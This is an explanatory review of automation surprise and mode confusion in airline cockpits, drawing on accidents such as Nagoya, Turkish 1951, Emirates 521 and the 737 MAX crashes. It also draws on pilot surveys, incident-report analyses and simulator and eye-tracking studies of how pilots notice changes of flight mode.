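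A pilot's control column moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can tilt the whole tailplane, which has a stronger effect. The first officer pushed the column forward to descend, while the autopilot, still in go-around mode, tilted the tailplane to make the aircraft climb. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft kept descending towards the runway. No alert drew the crew's attention to the tailplane, which moved from about 5 degrees nose-up to more than 12, close to its limit.

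The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the tailplane stayed where it was. When the thrust increased and the captain tried to go around, the nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The captain had recognised the mode by name, but he and the first officer seem not to have understood that the autopilot would keep opposing a pilot who pushed on the column. In most other modes, a firm push would have disconnected it. Japan's investigators also criticised the captain's delay in taking over and the way the two pilots shared the flying.

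The crew of an Airbus A310 flown by Interflug, the former East German airline, had the same struggle during a go-around at Moscow on 11 February 1991. They pushed against the autopilot while it was in go-around mode. The nose rose almost to the vertical, and the aircraft stalled repeatedly before the crew regained control and landed. In 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that made a hard push disconnect the autopilot in this mode as well, but China Airlines had not yet made the change on the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya.

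### An altimeter that read minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet on 25 February 2009. Its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed -8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), this reading caused the autothrottle to reduce thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. Nine people died in the crash, including all three pilots.

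The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. The crew were using the right autopilot, which took its height from the working right altimeter. So the autopilot went on following the glideslope and raised the nose as the speed fell, while the autothrottle kept the engines at idle. The annunciator showed "RETARD", the normal label for the last few feet of a landing.

The mode engaged when it was hardest to notice. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway in a way that left it above the glideslope, so the crew had to descend and slow down together. According to a timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the throttles closed at about the time the crew selected vertical speed mode to leave 2,000 feet. The crew needed idle thrust at that point, and it became dangerous only when they had slowed to their approach speed and the engines did not speed up again. They had also had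 trouble engaging both autopilots, as Turkish Airlines trained its pilots to do on such approaches. When they tried to engage the left one, it did not engage and the right one disconnected.

Lacagnina (2010), summarising the Dutch findings, writes that the pilots did not heed the loss of speed until the stick shaker activated, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still in the same mode and pulled them back. By the time the crew applied full thrust, the aircraft was too low to recover.

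Investigators have disagreed about how much the automation contributed to the crash. The Dutch board blamed "a convergence of circumstances", including air traffic control. Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study done for the board, treated the crash as an automation surprise and devoted a chapter to training and "buggy mental models". A 737 pilot could easily assume that with the right-hand autopilot on, the autothrottle would also use the right-hand altimeter. The board did not publish the study until 2020.

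But the same fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight flights, and those crews landed safely. A crew could therefore survive the misunderstanding if someone noticed what the throttles were doing, but nobody on flight 1951 noticed for well over a minute.

### Commands that had no effect

The commander of Emirates 521, a Boeing 777, decided to go around at Dubai on 3 August 2016 because the aircraft was floating too far down the runway. He pressed the go-around switch, which normally makes the autothrottle advance the levers to climb thrust. But the right wheels had touched the runway about two and a half seconds earlier, and the 777 disables this switch on the ground. Neither pilot knew the aircraft had touched down.

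The autothrottle label stayed at "IDLE". The commander pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lifted off again with its remaining speed and the help of a headwind. The co-pilot saw the climb on the vertical speed indicator and called "positive climb", and the crew raised the landing gear. With the engines still at idle, the aircraft reached 85 feet and began to sink. The commander thought windshear, a sudden change in the wind, was causing the loss of speed, and pushed the levers fully forward three seconds before the aircraft hit the runway. All 300 people on board survived, but an explosion killed a firefighter.

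The commander had practised 54 go-arounds in the simulator. According to the UAE General Civil Aviation Authority's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the normal go-arounds all began well above the runway, where the switch works. He had also practised going around after touchdown, but with the autothrottle switched off. He had learned that pressing the switch produces thrust, as it normally does, but his training had not included the case where it doesn't.

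The display showed the right mode, but the pilots would have had to notice that a label had failed to change. The Air Inter investigators had described the same difficulty in 1993. A box around a new mode can catch the eye, but nothing happens on the display when an expected mode fails to appear. The Emirates procedure required both pilots to check that thrust was increasing but didn't require either to say so aloud, so neither could tell that the other had missed the check. Boeing calculated that the pilots could still have flown away if they had added thrust as late as when they raised the gear.

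Boeing argued that alerts close to touchdown distract pilots. The investigators agreed, but thought the switch's logic could mislead a crew under pressure. They asked Boeing to add a warning for a go-around with too little thrust, and the FAA to study the switch logic with the company. They also thought it safer for pilots to push the levers forward by hand before pressing the switch.

A milder version of this problem occurred at Bristol on 4 March 2024, when a Boeing 737-800 was taking off for Gran Canaria with 169 people on board. The autothrottle disconnected as the pilot flying pressed the take-off switch. The pilot monitoring immediately put the arm switch back on, and both pilots believed this had restored the autothrottle, but it was only armed. The motors that move the thrust levers had no power, so the levers stayed where the pilot flying had left them.

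The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2024) found that the engines' fan speed was 84.5%, not the 92.8% the crew had calculated. The aircraft lifted off 260 metres before the end of the runway and crossed the end at about ten feet. The crew started to add power at 450 feet. If an engine had failed late in the take-off run and they had continued, the aircraft could not have climbed away without more thrust.

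The engine display showed the target in green and the actual value in white, and both pilots were supposed to compare them at 80 knots. The pilot flying was busy keeping the aircraft straight, and the investigators think his colleague probably read only the green number. Both had recently flown the 737 MAX almost exclusively. A MAX would have needed about 85% for this load, so the wrong value would not have looked strange to them.

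Unlike at Dubai, equipment had failed, probably because the motor that moves one of the thrust levers received too low a voltage. Boeing knew this problem well and had a newer part available, but did not require airlines to fit it to existing aircraft. It advised that a disconnect at this point is a system failure and that the crew should stop. The pilots understandably turned the autothrottle back on, as if it had merely been switched off. Had it stayed off with its warning showing, they would have had more reason to set the thrust by hand.

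### Does the label fit Air France 447?

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law. A flight control law counts as a mode here because it determines how the aircraft responds to the pilot's sidestick. In normal law, the A330 prevents a stall by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose, a protection that is lost in alternate law.

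The pilot flying repeatedly pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. This was a classic mode error if he thought normal law was still protecting him, but the recordings don't show whether he did. The displays showed the change of law, and the other co-pilot read part of the message aloud within seconds. The French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall, although the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They also thought the pilot may have feared he was flying too fast.

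The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, where the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again, and when he pulled back, it stopped. The flight director bars also disappeared and came back several times, and at times they indicated a nose-up input. A crew could easily have misread these changes, so mode confusion may well have contributed. But it is a poor label for the whole accident, because the pilots had lost track of the aircraft's basic state, including its speed and whether it was stalled.

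### Can a crew misread a mode they don't know about?

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit the definition more closely, although they are less like what people ordinarily call "confusion". Lion Air 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser (the tailplane) to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the airflow became too high. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights.

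Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS, and the annunciator had no label for it. The Lion Air crew saw airspeed and altitude warnings and felt the stick shaker, and the nose kept going down. The captain could stop the movement with the trim switches on his control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the crew lost control.

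By the definition in this literature, this was a mode confusion. The machine made an indirect mode change, and the pilots' mental model did not include the mode, as in Bredereke and Lankenau's toy example. But the pilots did not misread or forget the mode, because there was no indication of it and nobody had taught them about it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they already had a checklist, and would cut the power to its motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight eventually did so, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

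Before the Ethiopian crash, but after the first, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the symptoms and the checklist. The Ethiopian pilots cut power to the electric trim, but the engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and the faulty sensor readings. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the Ethiopian report said too little about how the crew had managed the aircraft's speed and the emergency.

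## How often does automation surprise pilots, and with what harm?

Accident reports leave out the flights on which a crew was just as confused but landed safely. Researchers have studied those flights by questioning pilots, reading the incident reports that pilots file, and sending observers on ordinary flights. Airline pilots seem to be surprised by automation a few times a year, and about nine in ten of these surprises have no consequences.

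### What pilots say when asked

Wiener surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they didn't understand.

Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline the same questions. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed. A "glass cockpit" has computer screens and a flight management system.

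| Statement | All pilots (135) | Under 1,200 hours' airline flying on the 737-300 | No earlier glass cockpit (104) | Earlier glass cockpit (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things still happen that surprise me | 67% | 79% | 72% | 42% |
| There are still modes and features I don't understand | 45% | 51% | 54% | 11% |

Sarter and Woods thought these results basically replicated Wiener's. That is fair for surprise, but the 45% who said there were modes they didn't understand is more than twice Wiener's figure. Experience may explain some of the gap, since the 737 pilots averaged only 944 hours on the aircraft. Of those with at least 1,200 hours, no more than a third said there were modes they didn't understand, and fewer than half were still surprised. Earlier time in a glass cockpit seems to help even more, but that column has only 19 pilots, and the 11% is two people.

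Only 15% of the airline's pilots replied, so we can't say much about its pilots as a whole. About 90 respondents said that the automation still surprised them. The true share among all the pilots could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those who didn't reply would have agreed, to 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but pilots who had a surprise to report were probably more inclined to reply.

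The question about understanding has another weakness, which would make the figure too low. A pilot who is unknowingly wrong about a mode will say he understands it. The instructor who taught Asiana's pilots in the 777 simulator for six years before learning about the gap in the plane's low-speed protection would presumably have said the same.

### What surprised them

Sarter and Woods were more interested in the incidents than in the percentages, and asked the pilots to describe as many as they could. Leaving out problems that only one pilot mentioned, they counted about 200 reports:

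| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation: how the system calculates and flies the path | 38 |
| Vertical navigation: other problems, including an approach mode that would not disengage | 25 |
| Data entry | 54 |
| Mode changes the pilot did not command | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
| Flight director commands that seemed wrong or abrupt | 11 |
| Losing track of which target is active | 10 |
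| Too many methods for the same task | 10 |
| Changes on one page of the computer that do not carry over to another | 9 |
| Effects of partial failures | 3 |

One crew had programmed a descent from cruise, but the aircraft stayed level when it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier held them at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they hadn't changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. The automation then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which took the aircraft to its maximum speed and set off an alert at air traffic control.

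The 54 data entry reports were due in large part to conditions at this airline, whose aircraft were flying with three slightly different versions of the software. An entry that worked in one version could be invalid in another. Most of these data entry reports are not mode confusions in the strict sense, but the 28 uncommanded changes are. Most often, the aircraft switched from vertical speed mode to level change (a mode in which pitch holds the speed) because its airspeed had strayed too far from the target.

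To check the survey results, one of the researchers watched ten crews in fifteen simulator sessions while they trained for the same aircraft. The crews learned the basic operations quickly. In the later sessions they had much the same problems as the pilots in the survey: vertical navigation, uncommanded mode changes, getting out of the approach mode, and choosing between methods. This suggests that the survey probably identified real problems, even though its percentages are uncertain.

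These early studies all covered aircraft with a similar approach to automation. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. They reasoned that surprises come from a mismatch between people and machines, so a different design should change how often pilots have problems and what kind. A320 pilots also described surprises, so the problem was not limited to Boeing's designs. But we can't tell from a collection of cases which manufacturer's pilots are surprised more often.

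### Three surprises a year

The best estimate of how often automation surprises pilots comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The estimate is about three surprises per pilot per year, or roughly one in every 110 flights for the typical pilot surveyed, who made 28 flights a month. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes, and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

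The same questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event (De Boer and Dekker, 2017, *Models of Automation Surprise*). Even a momentary surprise could count. One pilot wrote about an aircraft that can turn back towards the start of an approach if the crew reprograms the approach while flying it. He knew why it does this, but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

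In 10% of the events, the surprise led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong altitude or speed. One event, about 0.5% of the total, damaged the aircraft. At three surprises a year, a pilot would have a fairly serious one about every three years. De Boer and Hurts estimate one reportable event every one to three years.

The damage rate of one in 180 is unreliable because it rests on a single case. At that rate, an airline whose 1,000 pilots had 3,000 surprises a year would see about 17 of them damage an aircraft, which is hard to believe. Pilots asked for their last surprise may also have described their most memorable one. If so, the typical surprise is even milder than the survey suggests.

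De Boer and Dekker accept that the estimate of three a year may be biased because it relies on volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The survey also can't count mode confusions that ended before the pilot noticed anything odd.

### What the incident reports add

To assess harm, we have to look at incidents and accidents, and the fullest analysis of these is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group's three chairs came from the FAA, a pilots' union and an airline association. Sarter and Woods were both members, so the group's conclusions are not an independent check on theirs. The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, and 734 voluntary reports from pilots and others to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The accident reports stop at July 2009.

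| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and not ready to take over | 54% | 50% | 12% |

The working group selected events that involved managing the aircraft's flight path, and it warned that its percentages don't represent how often anything happens in accidents generally. The table therefore doesn't show that automation surprises contribute to nearly half of all accidents. The categories also overlap, and manual handling errors were more common than any of these problems, appearing in over 60% of the accidents it reviewed.

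The number of voluntary reports rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with pilots' understanding of the automation. Almost 60% of those in this set involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. Their monthly count peaked around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing new departure routes flown by computer. Air traffic authorities withdrew the routes to fix them, and the number of reports fell.

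Pilots who write these reports rarely blame their own poor understanding. The group found that problem in only 5% of the reports, compared with 34% of accidents. The accidents may have differed from the events in the reports, but people are also bad at noticing gaps in their own knowledge. Pilots admit to more of these gaps when asked. In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, 61% of airline pilots said they had repeatedly had trouble completing tasks with the flight management system in their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said they had been adequately prepared.

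The group's figures for mode errors are inconsistent. According to its main text, "mode selection errors" occurred in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26, but according to an appendix, the group identified only two. The group adds that investigators may not have the data to recognize such errors, since a flight recorder stores the mode but not what the pilot thought it was. The evidence therefore only narrows the count to somewhere between two and seven, plus an unknown number that nobody could detect.

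Only one of the group's sources, the line operations safety audit, gives the total number of flights needed to calculate a rate. In these audits, trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record what goes wrong, whether or not the crew would have reported it. The group had audit data from 9,155 flights. The observers rated the crew's handling of the automation as poor or marginal in about 12% of descents and landings, and as outstanding in about 8%. The crew's use of the modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings given in flight.

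Of the automation errors the observers saw, 63% had no consequence, and the other 37% were accompanied by a further error or an undesired aircraft state. The 37% isn't comparable to the 10% in the Dutch survey, because the observers included wrong settings that surprised nobody and counted a second error as a consequence even if the aircraft stayed where it should be. Observers also can't see what a pilot believes, so they will miss any confusion that doesn't lead to a visible mistake.

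### The accidents that did not happen

In 2013, the same group called commercial aviation the safest transportation system in the world, with the lowest accident rate in its history. It said the autopilot, autothrottle, flight director and flight management system had "contributed significantly" to that record. They reduce workload, save fuel and hold a flight path more precisely than a pilot can by hand. As an example of automation helping in an emergency, the group cited US Airways 1549, the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust in both engines. The NTSB said the aircraft's protection against raising the nose too far played a positive role.

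Nobody has separated automation's contribution to safety from that of training, procedures and safety data, which all improved over the same years. The records also overrepresent problems, because a pilot may file a report when the autopilot misses an altitude, but not when it holds one while the crew deals with a sick passenger. The group found very few sources of data on what goes right.

Automation has probably prevented many more accidents than mode confusion has caused, though no count exists of either. That is a good reason to keep autopilots and autothrottles, but it doesn't justify the design of every mode. The 777's autothrottle, for example, would have been just as useful on other flights if its low-speed protection had also worked in HOLD.

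### Too much trust, or the wrong idea?

De Boer and Dekker also used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of surprise. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a pilot comes to trust and rely on automation that has worked well for a long time, pays it less attention and loses track of what it is doing. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model, pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation until something fits so badly that they have to revise it. The first model would be a reason to make pilots less complacent, and the second a reason to prepare them for confusing situations.

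De Boer and Dekker drew three predictions from each model:

| Question | If the problem is too much trust | If the problem is making sense of the system | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a reduction in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered it? | An alert or a colleague | Often the pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% an alert; 5% a colleague |
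| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% "system malfunction"; 24% wrong input; 19% lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the data fitted the sense-making model on all three counts. The result on trust is the most convincing, although pilots who are surprised three times a year may have lowered their trust long before the latest event. The result on discovery is weaker because the survey asked people about surprises they had experienced, and most people who have been surprised will say they noticed it themselves. De Boer and Dekker concede that pilots may also prefer to remember solving the problem on their own, but find this a little far-fetched.

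The third result depends on how one interprets "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker count it as misunderstanding. They reason that certified aircraft systems seldom fail, so a pilot who reports a malfunction has probably misjudged a system that was working as designed. That will often be true, but the observers on normal flights recorded some kind of aircraft malfunction on about 20% of them, so some of these pilots may have reported real malfunctions.

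The percentages for causes also use different bases. The 12% for too much trust is its 38 mentions divided by all 315 reasons that pilots gave, while the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust would be 21%, slightly more than the 19% for lack of knowledge, if that 19% is also a share of events. When asked about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge as a slightly more frequent factor than too much trust (3.1 versus 2.9 on a six-point scale).

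The survey results therefore fit the sense-making model better, but only slightly. Both explanations can apply to the same event. The pilot flying Asiana 214, for example, misunderstood the autothrottle and trusted it too much. A questionnaire can't separate these causes well because it relies on what pilots remember noticing.

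## Why do trained pilots miss a change of mode?

In a simulator, researchers can put every pilot in the same awkward situation, watch what they do, record where they look, and ask what they think the automation is doing, so they don't have to rely on what pilots remember. These experiments point to three causes of missed mode changes: pilots have gaps in their mental models, the displays take knowledge to interpret, and pilots tend to look where experience has taught them to expect something.

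### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods built the problems from their survey into a 60-minute simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, in a trainer for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline and had about 1,000 hours each in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer noted what the pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

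Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but rarer situations caused much more trouble. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how he would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. He would have to disconnect the autothrottle, because below 64 knots it drives the thrust levers towards take-off thrust and would move them forward again after he pulled them back. At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD", and from then on the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

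Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. They described pulling the throttles back, selecting reverse thrust and braking by hand. When the researchers asked them directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realized they had missed that step. Two others weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Of the four pilots who included the step unprompted, one thought it was simply standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

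In a later paper, Sarter and Woods wrote that 65% of the pilots were not aware that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. That is 13 pilots, the 16 who left out the step minus the three who realized their mistake. The total rises to 14, or 70%, if it includes the pilot who gave the right answer without understanding it. The paper also reads as if the pilots had carried out an aborted take-off, when they had only answered a question about one. In a real one, some who left out the step might have disconnected the autothrottle out of habit, and some who gave the right answer might have forgotten it under stress.

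### Knowing a rule without using it

Sarter and Woods describe the three pilots who corrected themselves as having inert knowledge, meaning that they could state the relevant fact when asked but did not apply it when they needed it. A written test would not reveal this problem, because these pilots would pass. The evidence from this one question is thin, because it comes from only three people. The researchers also named the missing step in their follow-up question, so some of the pilots may have worked out the answer on the spot.

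The next problem came near the end of the flight. The autopilot was in approach mode and had locked on to the radio beams that lead to the runway. The researchers asked what the pilot would do if a controller told him to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. There were three ways to leave the mode: press the go-around buttons, turn off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all three, and seven knew none. Another seven mixed methods that work with methods that don't:

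- Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode.
- Five thought that choosing a different pitch mode would do it.
- Five thought that they had to turn off either the autopilot or the flight directors, but not both.
- Four thought that choosing a different roll mode would do it.

With another aircraft approaching, a pilot would have little time to find out which of these work.

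The pilots also had trouble predicting what the annunciator would show. Five of the 20 named both main autothrottle labels shown during the take-off roll, twelve named one, and three named neither. Only five knew the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available during descent. Recalling a label is harder than recognizing it, so some of these pilots would probably have understood the labels when they appeared. But a pilot who doesn't know which label should come next will find it harder to notice when that label doesn't appear.

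Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would fly the aircraft to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the two groups on the aborted take-off, the approach mode or the predictions.

### Why flying the aircraft doesn't fill the gaps

Even a thousand hours in an aircraft often doesn't teach a pilot how its automation works. Mumaw (2000) explained why in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research. Airlines taught the basics of the automation and expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. But pilots have no teacher there, the displays give little feedback about the state of the system, and its behavior can seem inconsistent because the rules are so complex. Pilots therefore learn a limited set of procedures that work,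 but not a framework for reasoning about unfamiliar cases. They may also not notice what they are missing, as one of Sarter and Woods's pilots told them afterwards: "I never knew that I did not know this."

Experience can also make a pilot's mental model less accurate by simplifying it. Denis Javaux, who tried to explain Sarter and Woods's results, described two ways this happens. In the first, a rule has a condition that is almost always met, so the pilot never has to think about the condition and forgets it. In the second, the pilot fills a gap in the model with a rule from similar modes. If pressing a button a second time cancels most modes, a pilot will naturally expect it to cancel approach mode too.

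The commander of Emirates 521 had learned in training that the go-around switch produces thrust, and may have had a model of the first kind. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that some pilots assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan (AeroSafety World, 2008). Not all of them do, and borrowed rules may explain the mistake.

A simplified model is easier to remember, and on nearly every flight it gives the right answer. If Javaux is right, pilots' mistakes should mostly involve conditions that rarely matter in normal flying. The results of the 737 experiment fit this prediction well, but Sarter and Woods didn't record how often each pilot had met each condition, so the experiment can't confirm the theory.

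### Where pilots look

A pilot with a good mental model still has to notice that the mode has changed. In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking study of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew an hour-long simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Sarter (2024) reports in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, that the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display and 25% at the navigation display. They looked at the annunciator for 2.5% of the time, or about a minute and a half. A typical glance at it lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other parts of the main display.

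These figures don't prove that pilots neglect the annunciator. Its labels are short, and they often stay the same for minutes at a time. What matters is whether the pilot looks when a label changes. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the results from the same study:

| Type of mode change | Share that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds |
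|---|---|
| The pilot made the change | 34% |
| The automation made the change, and the pilot probably expected it | 31% |
| The automation made the change, and the pilot was less likely to expect it | 40% |

The green box around a new label is gone within 20 seconds. A pilot who has just pressed a button has some reason to assume it worked, but the Bristol crew wrongly assumed the same about the autothrottle's arm switch.

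The same Boeing researchers report that 30–40% of changes "go undetected" despite the green box. That range is so close to the one in the table that it may come from the same data. If so, "undetected" is too strong, because an eye tracker records only where pilots looked, not what they knew.

Other studies in Sarter's review give different figures. Pilots in an Airbus A340 simulator spent 4.7% of their looking time on the annunciator. In a NASA study of crews flying approaches, at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. Modes change often during an approach, which may explain much of the difference.

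### Looking at a label without understanding it

During the cruise, the researchers gave the 747-400 pilots a new altitude. When a pilot entered it, the autopilot changed to a mode labelled "VNAV ALT". In this mode, the aircraft stays level at the point where its programmed descent should begin. To descend on time, the pilot had to return to a similar mode, "VNAV PTH".

Only four of the 20 did so. Nine of the other 16 looked at "VNAV ALT" and took no action. The remaining seven either never looked at it or looked while the eye tracker was losing data. Mumaw and Billman write in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that when the aircraft failed to descend, many of the pilots were surprised and didn't understand why.

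These nine pilots had a knowledge problem, but the display contributed to it. "VNAV ALT" is the correct name of the mode, but it doesn't show that the aircraft will fly past its descent point. The pilot has to remember what the mode does and apply that to an event that may be ten minutes away. Sarter and Woods therefore call mode labels a kind of raw data. The pilot also has to combine them with other information, such as the target altitude on the mode control panel and the programmed route on the navigation display.

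Some changes are hard to see because they remove something. Late in the 737 experiment, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet, which made the glideslope pointer and the flight director bars disappear from the main display. The researchers did not time the pilots' reactions precisely, but they reported that some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. About half the pilots knew what the failure meant for the aircraft.

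Pilots also seem to remember modes less well than flight data. In another experiment in Sarter's review, researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked them to recall what their instruments showed. The pilots recalled altitude, airspeed, engine power and position accurately. They could usually report that some mode was engaged, but not which one. They did worst on the vertical navigation modes, the most complicated group. The study was small and used a desktop simulator of an aircraft the pilots didn't normally fly, so it may exaggerate the problem.

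Three times in each flight of the 747-400 study, the researchers replaced a label with one that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. About half the pilots looked at the false label each time, for a total of 31 cases, but a pilot pointed out the error in only one of them.

This result is striking but easy to read too much into, because the false labels had no effect on how the aircraft flew. A pilot could reasonably have seen an odd label, checked that the speed and altitude were right, and carried on, perhaps without mentioning it. Mumaw and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the pilots looked at the label without taking it in, or they did not understand the modes well enough to know that it was wrong. The VNAV ALT test is better evidence, because there the label had consequences that the pilots failed to prevent.

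### Calling out what they expect to see

Many airlines require pilots to call out each mode change after reading it on the annunciator, so that both crew members know about it. Björklund and colleagues (2006) tested whether pilots do this. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots swapping roles. The 12 flights included 521 mode changes, and the eye trackers produced usable data for 418 of them.

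The pilots did not look at 40% of those changes within 20 seconds. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had triggered the change. The pilots made only 146 callouts. Mumaw and colleagues report that in 114 of these, the pilot had not looked at the annunciator before calling out the mode.

Those pilots were apparently announcing the mode they expected. They were probably right most of the time, since the automation mostly does what pilots expect. But a pilot who makes a callout this way isn't checking the display, and could mislead the other pilot, who has reason to think his colleague has just read the label.

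Mumaw and Billman warn against treating gaze as a direct record of attention. A pilot can notice movement from the corner of his eye, so some of the callers may have seen the green box appear. He can also look straight at a label while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman also found from interviews that pilots generally have a strong expectation of what they will see before they look. This lets them read an instrument in a fraction of a second, but it can also make them miss an unexpected value.

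The same thing can happen with the aircraft's path. The trade magazine Vertical describes simulator research by the psychologist Steve Jarvis in which experienced helicopter crews, after an unexpected event, stopped paying enough attention to the flight path and relied on what the aircraft should have been doing.

### How reliable automation teaches people to check less

Pilots' expectations come largely from what they have found when they looked before. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews on simulated arrivals at London Heathrow. Each crew flew with the autopilot on and with it off, and the pilots took turns in the two roles. The table shows how many seconds they spent looking at two displays during a segment of 375 seconds:

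| Display and pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude display, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36 | 50 |

Jarvis explains the change with a model of attention that has four factors. People look at something more often when it stands out, when they expect new information there and when that information is valuable to them, and less often when looking takes effort. With the autopilot on, the attitude display is as visible and as easy to look at as before, but a pilot who checks it will almost never find anything he needs to act on. After thousands of uneventful glances, he looks less often without ever deciding to. Jarvis therefore considers it unrealistic for regulators to tell pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying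 by hand.

The large drop for the pilot flying is weak evidence for this explanation, because he needs the attitude display to steer only when he flies by hand. The pilot monitoring isn't steering in either case, so his drop from 58 seconds to 40 is more informative. Jarvis did not measure what the pilots expected or change how reliable the autopilot was, so he only inferred the learning. He also did not report separately on the annunciator, but the same reasoning should apply there, because a pilot who checks it nearly always finds the mode he expected.

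With the autopilot on, the two pilots divided their attention between these displays in much the same way, which Jarvis calls parallel monitoring. Airlines count on the second pilot to catch what the first one misses, but that works less well if both have learned to look in the same places.

Mumaw and colleagues conclude that pilots cannot stay fully aware of everything throughout a working day, and that urging them to be vigilant will not help. They cite research in which people's performance on a monitoring task declined after as little as 15 minutes, even without interruptions.

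### A cause, or another name for the mistake?

In 1994, the NTSB reported that "inadequate monitoring" or cross-checking had played a part in 31 of 37 major accidents involving flight crews. Jarvis points out that in findings like this one, investigators infer inadequate monitoring from the fact that the crew missed something, not from evidence of how the crew was monitoring.

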